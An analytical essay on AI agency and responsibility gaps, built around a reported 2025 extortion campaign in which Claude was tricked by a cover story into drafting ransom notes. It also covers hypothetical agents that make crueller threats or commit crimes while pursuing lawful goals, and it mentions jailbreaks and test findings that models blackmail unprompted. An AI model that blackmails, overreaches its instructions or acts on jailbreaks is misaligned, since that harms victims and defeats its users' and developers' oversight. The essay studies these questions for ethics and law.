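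Johnson does not conclude that computers are neutral. Designers build them to respond to inputs in particular ways, and users use those responses for their own ends. A landmine that kills a child years after a war explodes without anyone's help, but because of what its designer and the soldiers who laid it intended. Johnson extends the point to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm and learns better methods as it goes. After a while, its designer and user may not know exactly how it works. In her view this changes nothing, because the program learns the way its designer programmed it to, and it acts with the designer and user instead of alone.

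Her best argument is that everything such a program does depends on the people who made and launched it. If we describe the program as an independent actor, we overlook them. They cannot excuse themselves by saying they did not foresee the details, because launching a program with unforeseeable effects is itself risky.

Someone can be responsible for a decision without having made it. If parents leave a toddler alone with a tin of paint and the toddler paints a neighbour's car, the parents may have to pay for the damage, even though the toddler chose what to paint. Johnson's point about risk shows that designers and users may have to answer for what a learning program does, but not that they decided it. An engineer who knows a landmine's design can say what will happen when someone steps on it, but nobody could have predicted a threat to a particular charity's donors by examining the intentions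 of Anthropic's engineers and the extortionist.

Johnson's appeal to freedom is also weak. She admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious and says we cannot know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles it. That leaves the question open, yet she concludes that computers can never be moral agents. List points out that courts use a more ordinary standard. A judge distinguishes a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker without asking whether the criminal was exempt from the laws of nature.

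Johnson and Powers (2009), in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, offer a version that suits AI agents better. They compare computer systems with people who act on behalf of others, such as lawyers and accountants. A tax accountant decides which deductions to claim, but does so in the client's interests. A computer likewise serves its user's interests, without having any of its own. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, similarly describes an AI agent as an "actor" that works on its user's behalf. He adds that the developer's instructions also limit what the agent may do for the user.

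Comparing the system to an accountant explains how it can make many choices while the purpose remains someone else's. But anyone who uses this comparison must give up the claim that the system is passive, since people hire accountants partly to make decisions. The remaining claim is about who must answer for those decisions. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2014) quotes two developers of software agents who think an owner should take responsibility for everything an agent might do as the owner's surrogate. That is stricter than how we treat human surrogates, since we do not usually blame a client whose accountant steals.

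### An agent that does not deserve blame

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that an agent needs neither a mind nor free will. They propose three conditions:

- *Interactivity*: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- *Autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

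Floridi and Sanders call such a system a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil, even if it bears no responsibility for them. Most other philosophers reserve the term for beings that deserve praise and blame, so in the more usual vocabulary, Floridi and Sanders are describing an agent that does not deserve blame.

Whether a system meets the conditions depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to track. An observer who tracks only the user's messages to Claude Code will see it act autonomously, because it can run many commands between messages. If the observer also tracks the result of each command, every step looks like a response to a stimulus. Adaptability also depends on what the observer tracks. The numbers that make up the model stay fixed during a session, but the agent's approach to a network can change after a failed attempt.

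This flexibility makes the conditions easy to meet. A thermostat that learns a family's routine and starts the heating before they come home arguably satisfies all three, and we gain little by calling it an agent. Johnson objects that an observer can always find a level at which the machine seems to act alone by ignoring the people around it. She thinks such levels are wrong for moral questions.

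List reaches a similar answer through a more demanding test, starting with organisations. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by its goals and information, which works better than describing each employee. List argues that if we cannot explain something's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it really is one, just as the usefulness of gravity in physics is a reason to believe in gravity. The pedestrians on a street fail this test, because treating them as a single agent explains nothing.

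List thinks the same reasoning applies to sophisticated AI systems. Their case is simpler in one respect, because a firm's decisions consist of what its members do, whereas designers and operators only influence an AI system from outside. He compares designers and operators to parents, who help to shape their children but do not make their adult children's decisions.

His later paper adds a test for whether an agent controls what it does. An intention controls an action if the action would not have happened without the intention, and would still have happened with it in similar circumstances. For the extortion campaign, this means asking whether the threats depended on what the model had learned and was trying to achieve. Anthropic reported that the ransom notes used the regulations of each victim's industry, which suggests that the threats did depend on these things. A proper experiment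 would be to give the model altered records, such as a charity's files with every donor removed, and see whether the threat changed, but Anthropic has not published one.

The most serious objection to this answer is that a language model's goals may be too unstable to count. A hired hacker still has aims when the job is over, but the same model that helps an extortionist in one session may help a hospital repair its defences in another, and it may contradict itself when someone rewords a question. Perhaps it has no beliefs or goals of its own and merely continues whatever its instructions suggest. List answers a different objection, that AI systems act only when someone prompts them, by saying that a system can be an agent for part of the time, like an animal that hibernates. This idea helps here too, because a goal can still explain how the model chose its threats in the extortion session,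 even if it behaves differently in other sessions and lacks a lasting character.

It is now harder to be sure that such an agent deserves no blame. Nyholm reserves the term "responsible agency" for agents that can understand criticism of what they do and either defend or change it on principle. He was writing about self-driving cars, which cannot discuss their reasons. Today's language models can discuss theirs at length, change course after criticism and refuse a task on moral grounds. People still dispute whether the models understand those reasons or only produce suitable words. We would think a person especially blameworthy if they could explain why extortion is wrong and then wrote a ransom note, but when a model does both, many people conclude that it never understood the explanation.

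In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that societies avoid this dispute by assigning AI systems particular responsibilities where doing so is useful, without first settling whether the systems are conscious or rational. Maritime law already lets people sue a ship when its owner is out of reach. Assigning responsibility this way may work well for obtaining compensation, but it doesn't establish who chose a threat, because a court can seize a ship without supposing that the ship chose anything.

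### People and machines acting together

The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued that when a person uses a gun, the action belongs to the person and gun together, an idea now often called distributed agency. In his view, "guns kill people" attributes too much of the action to the weapon, and "people kill people" attributes too little. He saw a person holding a gun as a new actor, which may pursue an aim that the person did not have before. For example, someone who meant only to hurt an enemy may decide to kill once they are holding a gun.

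The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek gave a related account of how technologies affect what people perceive and do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* quotes his description of artefacts as "active mediators" and gives the example of search engines, which influence what people see by ranking results. Verbeek's own best-known example is the ultrasound scan, which presents a fetus as a possible patient and can give expectant parents a decision that earlier generations never faced.

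Both accounts fit the extortion campaign well. An extortionist who receives a profit plan sees a stolen archive as a list of ways to make money. If the list includes the charity's donors, the extortionist may plan to threaten people who were not part of the original aim. This can happen even if the extortionist reads every word and approves every step, so the joint answer does not depend on how carefully anyone reviewed the model's work.

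The obvious objection to treating a person and their software as a combined agent is that it obscures who is to blame. An extortionist could use this view to shift some of the blame to the software. Kropp and Renner, who study automated healthcare, face a similar problem. They argue that people and machines depend on each other so closely that agency emerges from their interaction, so they have to ask what principles should guide responsibility. Floridi has argued that harm can result from many acts that are individually blameless, but in extortion one party wanted the money and knew that taking it was wrong.

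Defenders of distributed agency can reply that explaining how an action came about is different from assigning blame for it. When a gunman kills someone, both he and the gun contribute to the killing, but only he can understand that murder is wrong. Brey (2014) makes this distinction explicit by calling artefacts "moral factors", which affect what happens in a network without being moral agents. The reply works, but it means that assigning blame requires another theory.

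Nyholm gives the partners different ranks according to how sophisticated they are as agents. The simplest agents pursue goals in response to their surroundings. Those at the next level also follow rules, and supervised agents do so under an authority that can stop them. Responsible agents can discuss and defend what they do. A self-driving car is a supervised agent, and so is a child whose parent has told them to rake the leaves. Because the parent set the goal and watches over the work, Nyholm regards the raking as something they do together, even if the child does most of it.

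He then imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult planned the robbery and would step in if necessary. We blame the adult. Nyholm argues that the people who supervise a robot are likewise responsible for what they and the robot do together, however little of it they do themselves. He admits that it can be hard to say who these people are. A passenger may choose a car's destination while the manufacturer determines how it drives, and Nyholm leaves open how to divide responsibility between them.

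Köhler accepts that AI systems act under supervision but denies that they act *together* with their supervisors. Two friends on a walk are doing something together, unlike two strangers who happen to walk side by side. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, each friend intends that the two of them walk, each intends to do so through plans that fit with the other's, and both know all this. A self-driving car needs no such intention, because it only has to drive while its passenger uses it.

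Köhler therefore describes AI systems as instruments that are also agents. People already use animals this way, and we know roughly how to assign responsibility when they do. A trainer who sells a police dog must prepare it properly and warn the buyer of its dangers, and the handler must keep it away from bystanders. Köhler thinks similar duties apply to the makers and users of AI, and should be stricter because they have more control than dog trainers and handlers do.

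A language model comes closer to meeting Bratman's conditions than a car does, because it can draft plans with a user, adjust them to the user's orders and describe the aim as shared. But in the extortion campaign the user gave Claude a cover story, and a helper who believes such a story does not share the deceiver's plan (criminal law has a doctrine for people who use innocent helpers). The deception may have ended before Claude wrote the ransom notes, but there is no good evidence that Claude and the user ever had a joint intention. Nyholm's account also requires a supervisor. The operators of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign clearly qualify, because they approved each break-in. An extortionist who could have stopped Claude but never read its notes was supervising it only in a weak sense.

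### Text prediction and training

Some people would object that a language model only predicts text and so doesn't choose anything. The phrase "stochastic parrot", from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, expresses a similar doubt. On this view, the model strings words together according to statistical patterns and has no beliefs about the world.

Describing how a system produces its output does not tell us what else is true of it. List points out that we can correctly describe the same computer as electricity flowing through chips, as a series of logical operations or as a program. He also cites the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that a system trained to predict text may develop something like beliefs because they help it predict. For instance, keeping track of where a charity's money comes from helps a system continue a detailed analysis of the charity's accounts.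 List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that encode places and dates. This is evidence that models represent some facts about the world, though it does not show that Claude represented its victims accurately.

A related objection is that a computer could never have acted differently, because each of its states follows from the one before. List answers that this is true only at the level of its circuits. If we describe the system by its goals and information, as we do with people, more than one next step is possible.

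The other common objection is that a model's choices only reflect its training. People's choices reflect their upbringing, and we still call them choices. But developers can adjust a model's dispositions more deliberately and precisely than parents can adjust a child's, which may well increase what developers have to answer for. That control doesn't support the passivity claim, which is about the *user's* decisions. If training explains why a model proposed a particular threat, then part of the explanation lies with the developer and the people who wrote the training text, but the extortionist still did not make the decision.

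### What choosing requires

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "choose", which can mean at least four things.

| Sense of "choose" | Example | Does it need consciousness? | Does it need moral understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle which of several things happens | A tossed coin | No | No |
| Compare options in the light of facts and a goal | A chess engine | Disputed; no on List's account | No |
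| Prefer an option because one cares about the result | A dog that ignores a command | Probably | No |
| Take an option knowing that it is right or wrong | A hired hacker | Disputed | Yes |

In the argument against passivity, "choose" means comparing options. List thinks a system could do this without conscious experience, because his conditions concern how its internal states guide its behaviour, which an observer can investigate from outside. Some philosophers disagree because they think only something conscious can have real beliefs or goals.

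Suppose Claude is not conscious and so, strictly speaking, made no decisions. This would barely support the claim that Claude was passive, because the extortionist did not decide the content of the threats they never read either. That content would still have come from a process that weighed facts about the victims, whatever we call it. The neutral-tool view holds only if the user's decisions account for everything morally important about what the tool does, and here they would not.

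### Who chose the threat?

Suppose an extortionist sends a model-written ransom note without reading it, and the note threatens to report the victim to its regulator. On Johnson's account, the extortionist makes the threat using a system that other people designed to produce such text on request. The model's selection of the threat is part of the extortionist's act, just as the worm's new methods were part of its user's act. On the surrogate version, the model does select the threat, but on the extortionist's behalf.

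List's account implies that the model chose the threat if its information and goal explain the choice. It also implies that the extortionist chose to extort and to let a model work out how. The model would deserve blame only if it could also judge that the threat was wrong and respond to that judgement. For Latour, neither chose the threat alone, because it came from an extortionist who wanted money together with a model that had found the victim's weak point. Nyholm would add that the extortionist was in charge and is the one to blame.

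Köhler's idea of an instrument that is also an agent seems to fit the case best. It lets us say that the model chose the threat, which the passivity claim denies, without treating the model as an accomplice. Similarly, a handler who sets a dog on a crowd is to blame for the bite even without having chosen the victim.

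## The responsibility gap argument

A dog handler knows that dogs bite and can keep hold of the lead, but the people who make and use an AI system may know less about what it will do and have less control over it. If they could neither foresee nor prevent a harm it caused, blaming them would seem unfair. If the system cannot deserve blame either, the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for blame but we cannot fairly blame anyone.

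### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the problem. We can set out his argument as four premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and enough knowledge to foresee it.
2. The makers of a learning machine lack this control and foresight for some of what it does.
3. Its users lack them too.
4. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
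5. Therefore, for some of what it does, nobody deserves blame.

The premise about control and foresight fits how people normally treat machines. If someone burns down their house with an ordinary candle, we hold them responsible, but if the candle explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible. Matthias explains the difference by the operating instructions, which for a candle are mostly unwritten. Instructions give the user control over a device by describing what it will do. Sometimes nobody is at fault. If a NASA technician is steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole, we call that an accident and society bears the cost.

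Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and learns from its own pictures which ground is easy to cross. If it drives into a hole, the technician can point out that no command sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered on Mars. Matthias also imagines a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach a minimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Mistakes in an ordinary program are the programmer's, but a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some mistakes in order to learn.

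Today's language models do their learning mostly before anyone uses them, so they differ somewhat from the machines Matthias had in mind. But he also argued that neural networks contain no list of rules their makers could inspect. Makers can test a network, but they cannot tell by inspecting it what it will do in a situation they never tested, and an AI agent works with files and websites its makers never see. These limits support the premises about makers and users if foreseeing an outcome means predicting the particular act.

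### Weapons and punishment

Matthias argues mainly about makers and users. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, also considers whether the machine itself could be held responsible. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot had done this, we would charge the pilot with a war crime.

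The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, they also cannot predict its choices, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon into battle, much as officers do when they order artillery fire. But a shell does not select whom to hit, and Sparrow thinks that the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible. Blaming the machine makes sense only if we could punish it. Punishment requires suffering, and it is hard to imagine a robot suffering if an army docked its wages or destroyed it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

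The comparison with parents is weaker than it looks. Parents stop being responsible for what their children do because adult children can be held responsible for their own actions. If Sparrow is right about the machine, it never reaches that stage. Its programmers are more like parents who left a toddler unsupervised and are responsible for the damage.

Sparrow's doubts about human approval are more persuasive. He expects combat to become too fast for people to approve every attack. Even when people do approve an attack, they may depend on a machine for the facts. If a fighter pilot fires because a computer has wrongly marked an aircraft as hostile, the pilot has made the final decision, but it is unclear how far we can blame the pilot for the mistake.

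Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) concentrates on punishment. He argues that people who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and that robots will cause more harm as they do more. On the account he uses, a person deserves punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. Robots lack the mental capacities to meet this condition, and their makers often won't meet it either. People will therefore want to punish someone when no one deserves it, which Danaher calls a retribution gap. He is less worried about compensation, because victims can get it through insurance and stricter liability rules even when no one is guilty.

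Someone who believes in deserved punishment could object that if nobody deserves it, nobody is escaping it. Danaher accepts this. His gap is between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves, and one danger is that people will find a scapegoat. He also describes a partial gap, in which a robot's makers deserve some blame, but much less than would seem to fit the harm.

### Four kinds of gap

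Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the debate has run several problems together. They distinguish four:

- A *culpability gap* arises when everyone involved in a harm has a legitimate excuse. An example is a crash involving an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- A *moral accountability gap* arises when people cannot explain their actions to each other. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis.
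- A *public accountability gap* arises when public bodies cannot explain their decisions to citizens, for instance because a private contractor wrote the software that allocates welfare benefits and will not disclose how it works.
- An *active responsibility gap* arises when people who design or use AI do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. A manager may sincerely believe that her product's effect on privacy is not her concern.

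Matthias and Sparrow write about culpability. An extortionist who sends a model's threat without reading it can be fully culpable but unable to explain to the victim why the model chose that threat, which leaves a gap in moral accountability.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that culpability gaps are older than learning machines, since large organisations can do harm through many people's small contributions. They criticise Matthias for treating the gap as new and intractable, and are equally critical of people who dismiss it. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, for example, accept that AI may cause some harms for which nobody is culpable, but compare these to the collapse of a bridge whose builders took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what precautions are reasonable for a bridge, whereas people are still trying to work this out for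 AI.

### Control over the act and control over the risk

Johannes Himmelreich rejects the premise that users lack control. In a 2019 paper on autonomous weapons, he argues that commanders control whether such weapons inflict harm, and that people can be responsible because they are in command. Danaher discusses a similar proposal, which he takes from Thomas Hellström, to hold a company's senior managers responsible for its robots as the military holds commanders responsible for their troops. Danaher grants that this might work, partly because managers would know the rule before they released any robots.

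Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that people can be to blame for outcomes they could not predict. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks. She cannot predict exactly what it will do or control it once it leaves, and it injures bystanders. She is still to blame because she was careless. She would be more to blame if she had known the risk was high, and more still if she had wanted to hurt someone. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only when harm results from neither carelessness nor malice. Those who believe in such gaps must therefore identify careful, well-meant conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is blameless with an autonomous one because of its autonomy. He thinks they have not done so.

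This is the best reply to Matthias because it shows that his first premise is ambiguous. If the premise requires control over the particular act, it is false, since the engineer is to blame despite having had no such control. If it requires only control over the risk, it is plausible, but makers and users usually have some of that control, since they decide what to build, what access to give it and whether to switch it on.

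However, having some control over an outcome is not enough to make someone blameworthy for it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) formally defines an agent as responsible for an outcome if some action open to that agent would have prevented it, whatever anyone else did. In one of the paper's examples, a man brakes at a yellow light and is hit from behind by a lorry too heavy to stop in time. He counts as responsible, because driving on would have prevented the collision, and the lorry driver does not. Yet hardly anyone would blame him. On the same definition, anyone who starts an AI agent is responsible for whatever it does, since they could have left it off. Whether they are to blame depends on what they could foresee and how careful they were.

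In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) reply to the premise about makers. They argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because a harm done by an autonomous machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is what they call a control gap, which exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable. One advantage of this view is that we can look for a control gap before anyone is hurt. But a machine with an acceptable level of risk will still do harm occasionally, and people who think those harms call for blame will not be satisfied to hear that they were blameless.

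Some critics also dispute the premise that the machine cannot deserve blame. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues that some AI systems can be responsible in a limited sense, because their actions can show something like ill will or indifference. This kind of responsibility does not require that we be able to punish the system, so the view avoids Sparrow's objection, but it depends on whether such systems really care about anything.

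### Does a gap matter, and can people close it?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He thinks Matthias's idea of holding someone responsible is too rigid. As a passage quoted in *Find the Gap* shows, he thinks we often hold people to account to help them learn from their mistakes and to discourage further harm, not because they deserve to suffer. We can hold designers and users to account in this way even if none of them foresaw the outcome. Tigard's reply works well for some of the purposes of blame, but it is less helpful to a victim who wants to know whether anyone wronged them, since a company can learn from an accident that was nobody's fault.

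Königs's second challenge is that gaps would not matter much even if they existed. He argues that people would still have reason to take care, even when they cannot fairly be blamed for what a machine does, because carelessness and malice would remain blameworthy. He also doubts Sparrow's claim that killing without anyone being responsible disrespects the enemy, because an army can show respect in other ways, most importantly by avoiding killing civilians. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This dispute is partly about words, since Königs defines a gap as an absence of responsibility caused by a machine's autonomy, and says he would deny that gaps exist if the definition also required blame to be appropriate. Danaher goes further than Königs in *Tragic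 Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, suggesting that some gaps may be welcome because machines could relieve people of the burden of making tragic choices.

Kiener (2022) assumes for the sake of argument that gaps exist and asks whether people can close them at will by declaring that they take responsibility. Consent works like this, since saying yes can make something permissible. Kiener doubts that anyone can make themselves blameworthy this way, but thinks people can make themselves answerable, which means taking on a duty to explain and justify what happened. He seems right about blame. If a manager with no connection to the lift offered to be blamed for the executive's long wait, we might admire the gesture, but we would not think the manager had done anything wrong.

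### Three versions of one case

How large a gap is depends on what the user wanted and could foresee. Suppose an AI agent threatens a charity that runs refuges for women who have left violent partners. The story has three versions:

- *The expected threat.* The user tells the agent to extort money from the charity and leaves the choice of threat open. The agent threatens to publish the staff's salaries, which is roughly what the user had in mind.
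- *The crueller threat.* The user gives the same instruction, but the agent finds the women's new addresses and threatens to send them to their former partners. The user never imagined this.
- *The lawful request.* The user asks the agent to earn money as a freelance programmer. The charity hires it to repair a database, where it finds the addresses and, without being told to, makes the same threat.

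When the user expected the threat, Königs's point about malice shows that there is no culpability gap. The user did not know the wording or which records the agent would use, but knew that someone would receive a threat and wanted that to happen. The real extortion campaign of 2025 fits this version if the extortionist expected threats like those Claude proposed. Otherwise, it is closer to the next version.

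The crueller threat is a harder case, because malice does not make a person responsible for everything that follows from it. If a robber driving carefully to a bank hits a child who runs out between parked cars, malice explains why the robber was on that road, but we do not blame the robber for the injury as we do for the robbery. We therefore need to know whether the intention to extort includes the crueller threat.

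We can test the argument on human accomplices. Suppose a moneylender pays a man to frighten a debtor. If he leaves the method to the man, who then smashes the debtor's windows, the moneylender is still to blame, even if he had pictured a phone call. If the man kidnaps the debtor's daughter, the moneylender's blame depends on what he knew and said. He is to blame if he knew the man was violent and told him to do whatever worked. He is much less to blame if he had good reason to think the man would never hurt anyone and told him only to send a letter. If the man steals a neighbour's car for himself on the way home, the theft has nothing to do with the moneylender's plan.

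These examples suggest that a person's intention to commit a type of wrong covers a particular form of it when that form serves the same purpose, the plan left room for it and the person could have foreseen something like it. UK law has related requirements for accessories. Krook explains that they must intend to assist or encourage the crime and know the facts that make it criminal.

By this test, the user is to blame for the crueller threat. Sending the addresses served the extortion, and the user's instruction did not rule it out. The user did not imagine this threat but easily could have, because an agent trying to make a refuge pay is likely to find what the refuge most needs to protect. The user would have a better excuse if they had told the agent to threaten only the publication of salaries and had good reason to expect it to obey.

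Even so, the case differs from the kidnapping in one way. If the hired man goes further than the moneylender expected, he deserves blame for doing so. If the AI agent goes further and is not a moral agent, nobody deserves that blame. This is the partial gap that Danaher describes. Königs does not address it, because he assumes for simplicity that a machine's autonomy cancels responsibility completely or not at all.

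The partial gap is probably small. The user does not inherit the hired man's share of the blame, because blame is not a fixed quantity that someone has to absorb, but the user's own share is already large. If two extortionists give identical instructions, and one gets the threat about salaries while the other gets the threat about addresses, they have taken the same risk and differ only in luck. Yet people commonly judge a drunk driver who kills someone more harshly than one who gets home safely. If they are right to do so, the extortionist who got the threat about addresses is more to blame, and most of the gap disappears. If they are wrong, both extortionists are equally to blame for taking the risk, and the extra cruelty adds nothing to anyone's guilt.

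The case for a responsibility gap is strongest when the user's request is lawful. The user had no malice, so Königs's constraint leaves only carelessness as a ground for blame. A user who tells an agent to make money by any means, gives it access to everything and never checks its work is careless. But suppose the user chose a reputable product, gave it sensible instructions and checked its work regularly. It would be hard to blame that user for a threat the agent sent between checks. Krook describes a similar scenario, in which an agent commits a crime while pursuing a legal objective. He adds that the agent could hire people through freelance platforms for physical tasks, and that they might not know they were taking part in a crime.

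The developer is a more likely target for blame. Developers know from tests that models sometimes resort to blackmail without being asked, even if they cannot predict when. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it does not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But a carmaker that knows one set of brakes in a thousand will fail cannot excuse itself by saying it did not know which car would crash. It must reduce the risk and warn its customers, or stop selling the car. The more often developers see a type of failure in tests, the weaker their claim that they could not have foreseen it.

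If the maker did everything it reasonably could, and the risk was low enough to justify releasing the product, there may be nobody to blame. Himmelreich's definition of a gap, which Königs quotes, fits this case well. There is a gap when a minimal agent (one that can act but cannot be responsible) does something for which nobody is responsible, although a human who did the same thing would be. A human programmer who threatened the refuge would clearly be to blame. The threat differs from the collapse of a well-built bridge, to which Simpson and Müller could compare it, because the system picked out the women's greatest fear and used it to demand money. This resembles human wrongdoing, which makes blame seem called for, so having nobody to blame is more disturbing here than in the bridge case.

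### Supervising an agent in advance

A user could avoid some of these problems by approving every action, but this would defeat the purpose of using an agent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she reviews each one, the agent saves her little work, but if she only looks at overall patterns, she may discover a harm too late. Baum and colleagues propose that she do more of the supervision beforehand, by specifying rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and consult her. She would later inspect its records and revise the rules.

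They divide possible failures into four kinds: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In the case of the lawful request, the user may never have told the agent not to use clients' private data, or the system may not have turned that instruction into a workable constraint. The agent may have broken a clear rule, or the user may have ignored earlier warning signs in its records. An omitted rule or an ignored warning suggests that the user was careless, whereas a broken rule points to the maker.

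Baum and colleagues also argue that the person who sets the rules is answerable for what the agent does, even if they are not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability. It would require the user in the lawful-request case to explain to the refuge what the agent was supposed to do, what limits it had and why those limits failed. This would help close the moral accountability gap but leave the culpability gap open, since a careful user could give a complete and honest explanation and still not deserve blame.

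Inspection can also reveal hidden blame. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the concept of a responsibility gap in two. One of the resulting concepts, an "epistemic responsibility gap", concerns what we know about responsibility. In the 2025 extortion campaign, a record of when the extortionist opened each note would help show whether they chose to make a cruel threat or took the risk of making one.

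## How the law treats a crime carried out through another

Criminal courts have long dealt with people who commit crimes through someone else. Suppose a smuggler hides cocaine in the lining of a suitcase and pays a student to take it to London, telling her it contains only clothes. She carries the drugs through customs, but she is not guilty of smuggling because she doesn't know about them. The smuggler is as guilty as if he had carried the case himself. Lawyers call the student an innocent agent, meaning a person who isn't guilty of the crime someone else commits through them.

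Krook explains that in English law, people can be innocent agents because they do not know what they are involved in, are insane or are under ten. In one old case he describes, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, but not his wife.

An English case from 1840 goes further. Catherine Michael wanted her baby dead, so she gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and called it medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. Days later, the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. Michael was convicted of murder, although nobody had told the boy to do anything.

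The legal scholar Glanville Williams, whom Krook quotes, compared the innocent agent to a puppet. The comparison is accurate about who bears the guilt but misleading about who makes choices. The student chose her own route through the airport, and the boy decided to open the bottle. The law can therefore hold one person fully guilty of what another being chose to do, so the claim that users are responsible does not depend on the claim that AI systems are passive.

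The doctrine is about people, and courts currently treat an AI system as software or property. The result for the extortionist in the 2025 campaign would be much the same if they treated it as a person. English law defines blackmail as making an unwarranted demand with menaces, in order to gain something or cause someone a loss. Threats to publish salaries or write to donors are menaces, and an extortionist who uses a model for such demands is making them through it. The model's strategic choices would hardly affect the verdict, though they might affect the sentence.

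A human helper who knows about the plan is not an innocent agent. If a client hires a hacker to extort money from a charity, the hacker is guilty of blackmail and the client is guilty as an accessory, someone who intentionally encourages or assists a crime. English courts can punish an accessory as severely as the person who carried out the crime, so the hacker's guilt does little to protect the client.

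### When a second person's choice breaks the chain

An extortionist might also argue that the model's decision came between the instruction and the harm. This argument would rely on a rule that the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out in *Causation in the Law*. The first person's criminal responsibility normally ends if a second person makes a free, deliberate and informed choice to exploit the situation, provided the two are not acting together. For example, if a camper leaves a fire smouldering and a stranger uses the embers to burn down a barn, the stranger is the legal cause of the barn fire.

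In 2007 the House of Lords applied the rule to Kennedy, who had prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who then injected himself and died. It held that Kennedy was not guilty of manslaughter, because the other man had made a free and informed choice to inject himself. The Court of Appeal (2026) returned to the rule in Benjamin Field's case, where it had to consider whether the victim, Peter Farquhar, had made an informed decision to drink whisky. The prosecution argued that he had not, because he did not know the truth about the person he was with. *The Doctrine of Causation* criticises courts for applying the rule inconsistently, and argues that without a clear definition of a voluntary act they fall back on moral judgement.

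The extortionist could argue that the model's choice was free, deliberate and informed, because the model compared several threats, had details of the victim's finances and was able to refuse. But a model misled by a cover story about security testing is not well informed, and people dispute whether a trained system acts freely at all. The rule also refers to a second *person*. Even if a court accepted that the model was a free and informed person, the extortionist's argument would fail because the model was working for the extortionist. Hart and Honoré's rule does not relieve people of responsibility for the acts of those they are acting with, so a client cannot escape liability by saying that the hired hacker chose the threat.

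If a court overlooked this and held that the model had broken the chain of causation, the extortionist would no longer count as the person who committed the blackmail. Had he used a human hacker, he would still be an accessory to the hacker's crime. But a model cannot commit a crime under current law, so there might be no crime for him to be an accessory to, and he might escape liability for the blackmail. This defence requires the court to treat the model as enough of a person to take over the crime but not enough to be guilty of it, and it is hard to see why a court would accept both.

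The rule is more useful to developers. An extortionist who misuses Claude acts deliberately, knows what he is doing and is not working with Anthropic, so his choice could break the chain of causation between Anthropic's conduct and the harm. Krook expects developers to use this defence when a user has jailbroken a model (got around its safeguards). He would allow it only for sophisticated jailbreaks, and would require the developer to identify the user and prove the jailbreak. The developer might also have to show that its safeguards were good enough. This seems right, because a security guard whose job is to stop burglars cannot excuse sleeping through a burglary by saying that the burglar acted freely.

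### Crimes that nobody intended

Existing law has more difficulty when no identifiable person wanted the crime. Krook builds his paper around three scenarios:

- *An agent exceeds a lawful instruction.* A user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to run its meetings. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee this one, and the people it hired may not have known what they were part of.
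- *An agent serves an anonymous user.* Without the user's identity or instructions, prosecutors cannot tell whether the agent obeyed an order or departed from one. The only people they can find may be the workers it hired, which creates a temptation to blame them.
- *A team of agents commits the crime.* One agent recruits others, perhaps built by different companies, and each handles a small part. It becomes harder to show that the user or any developer foresaw the result.

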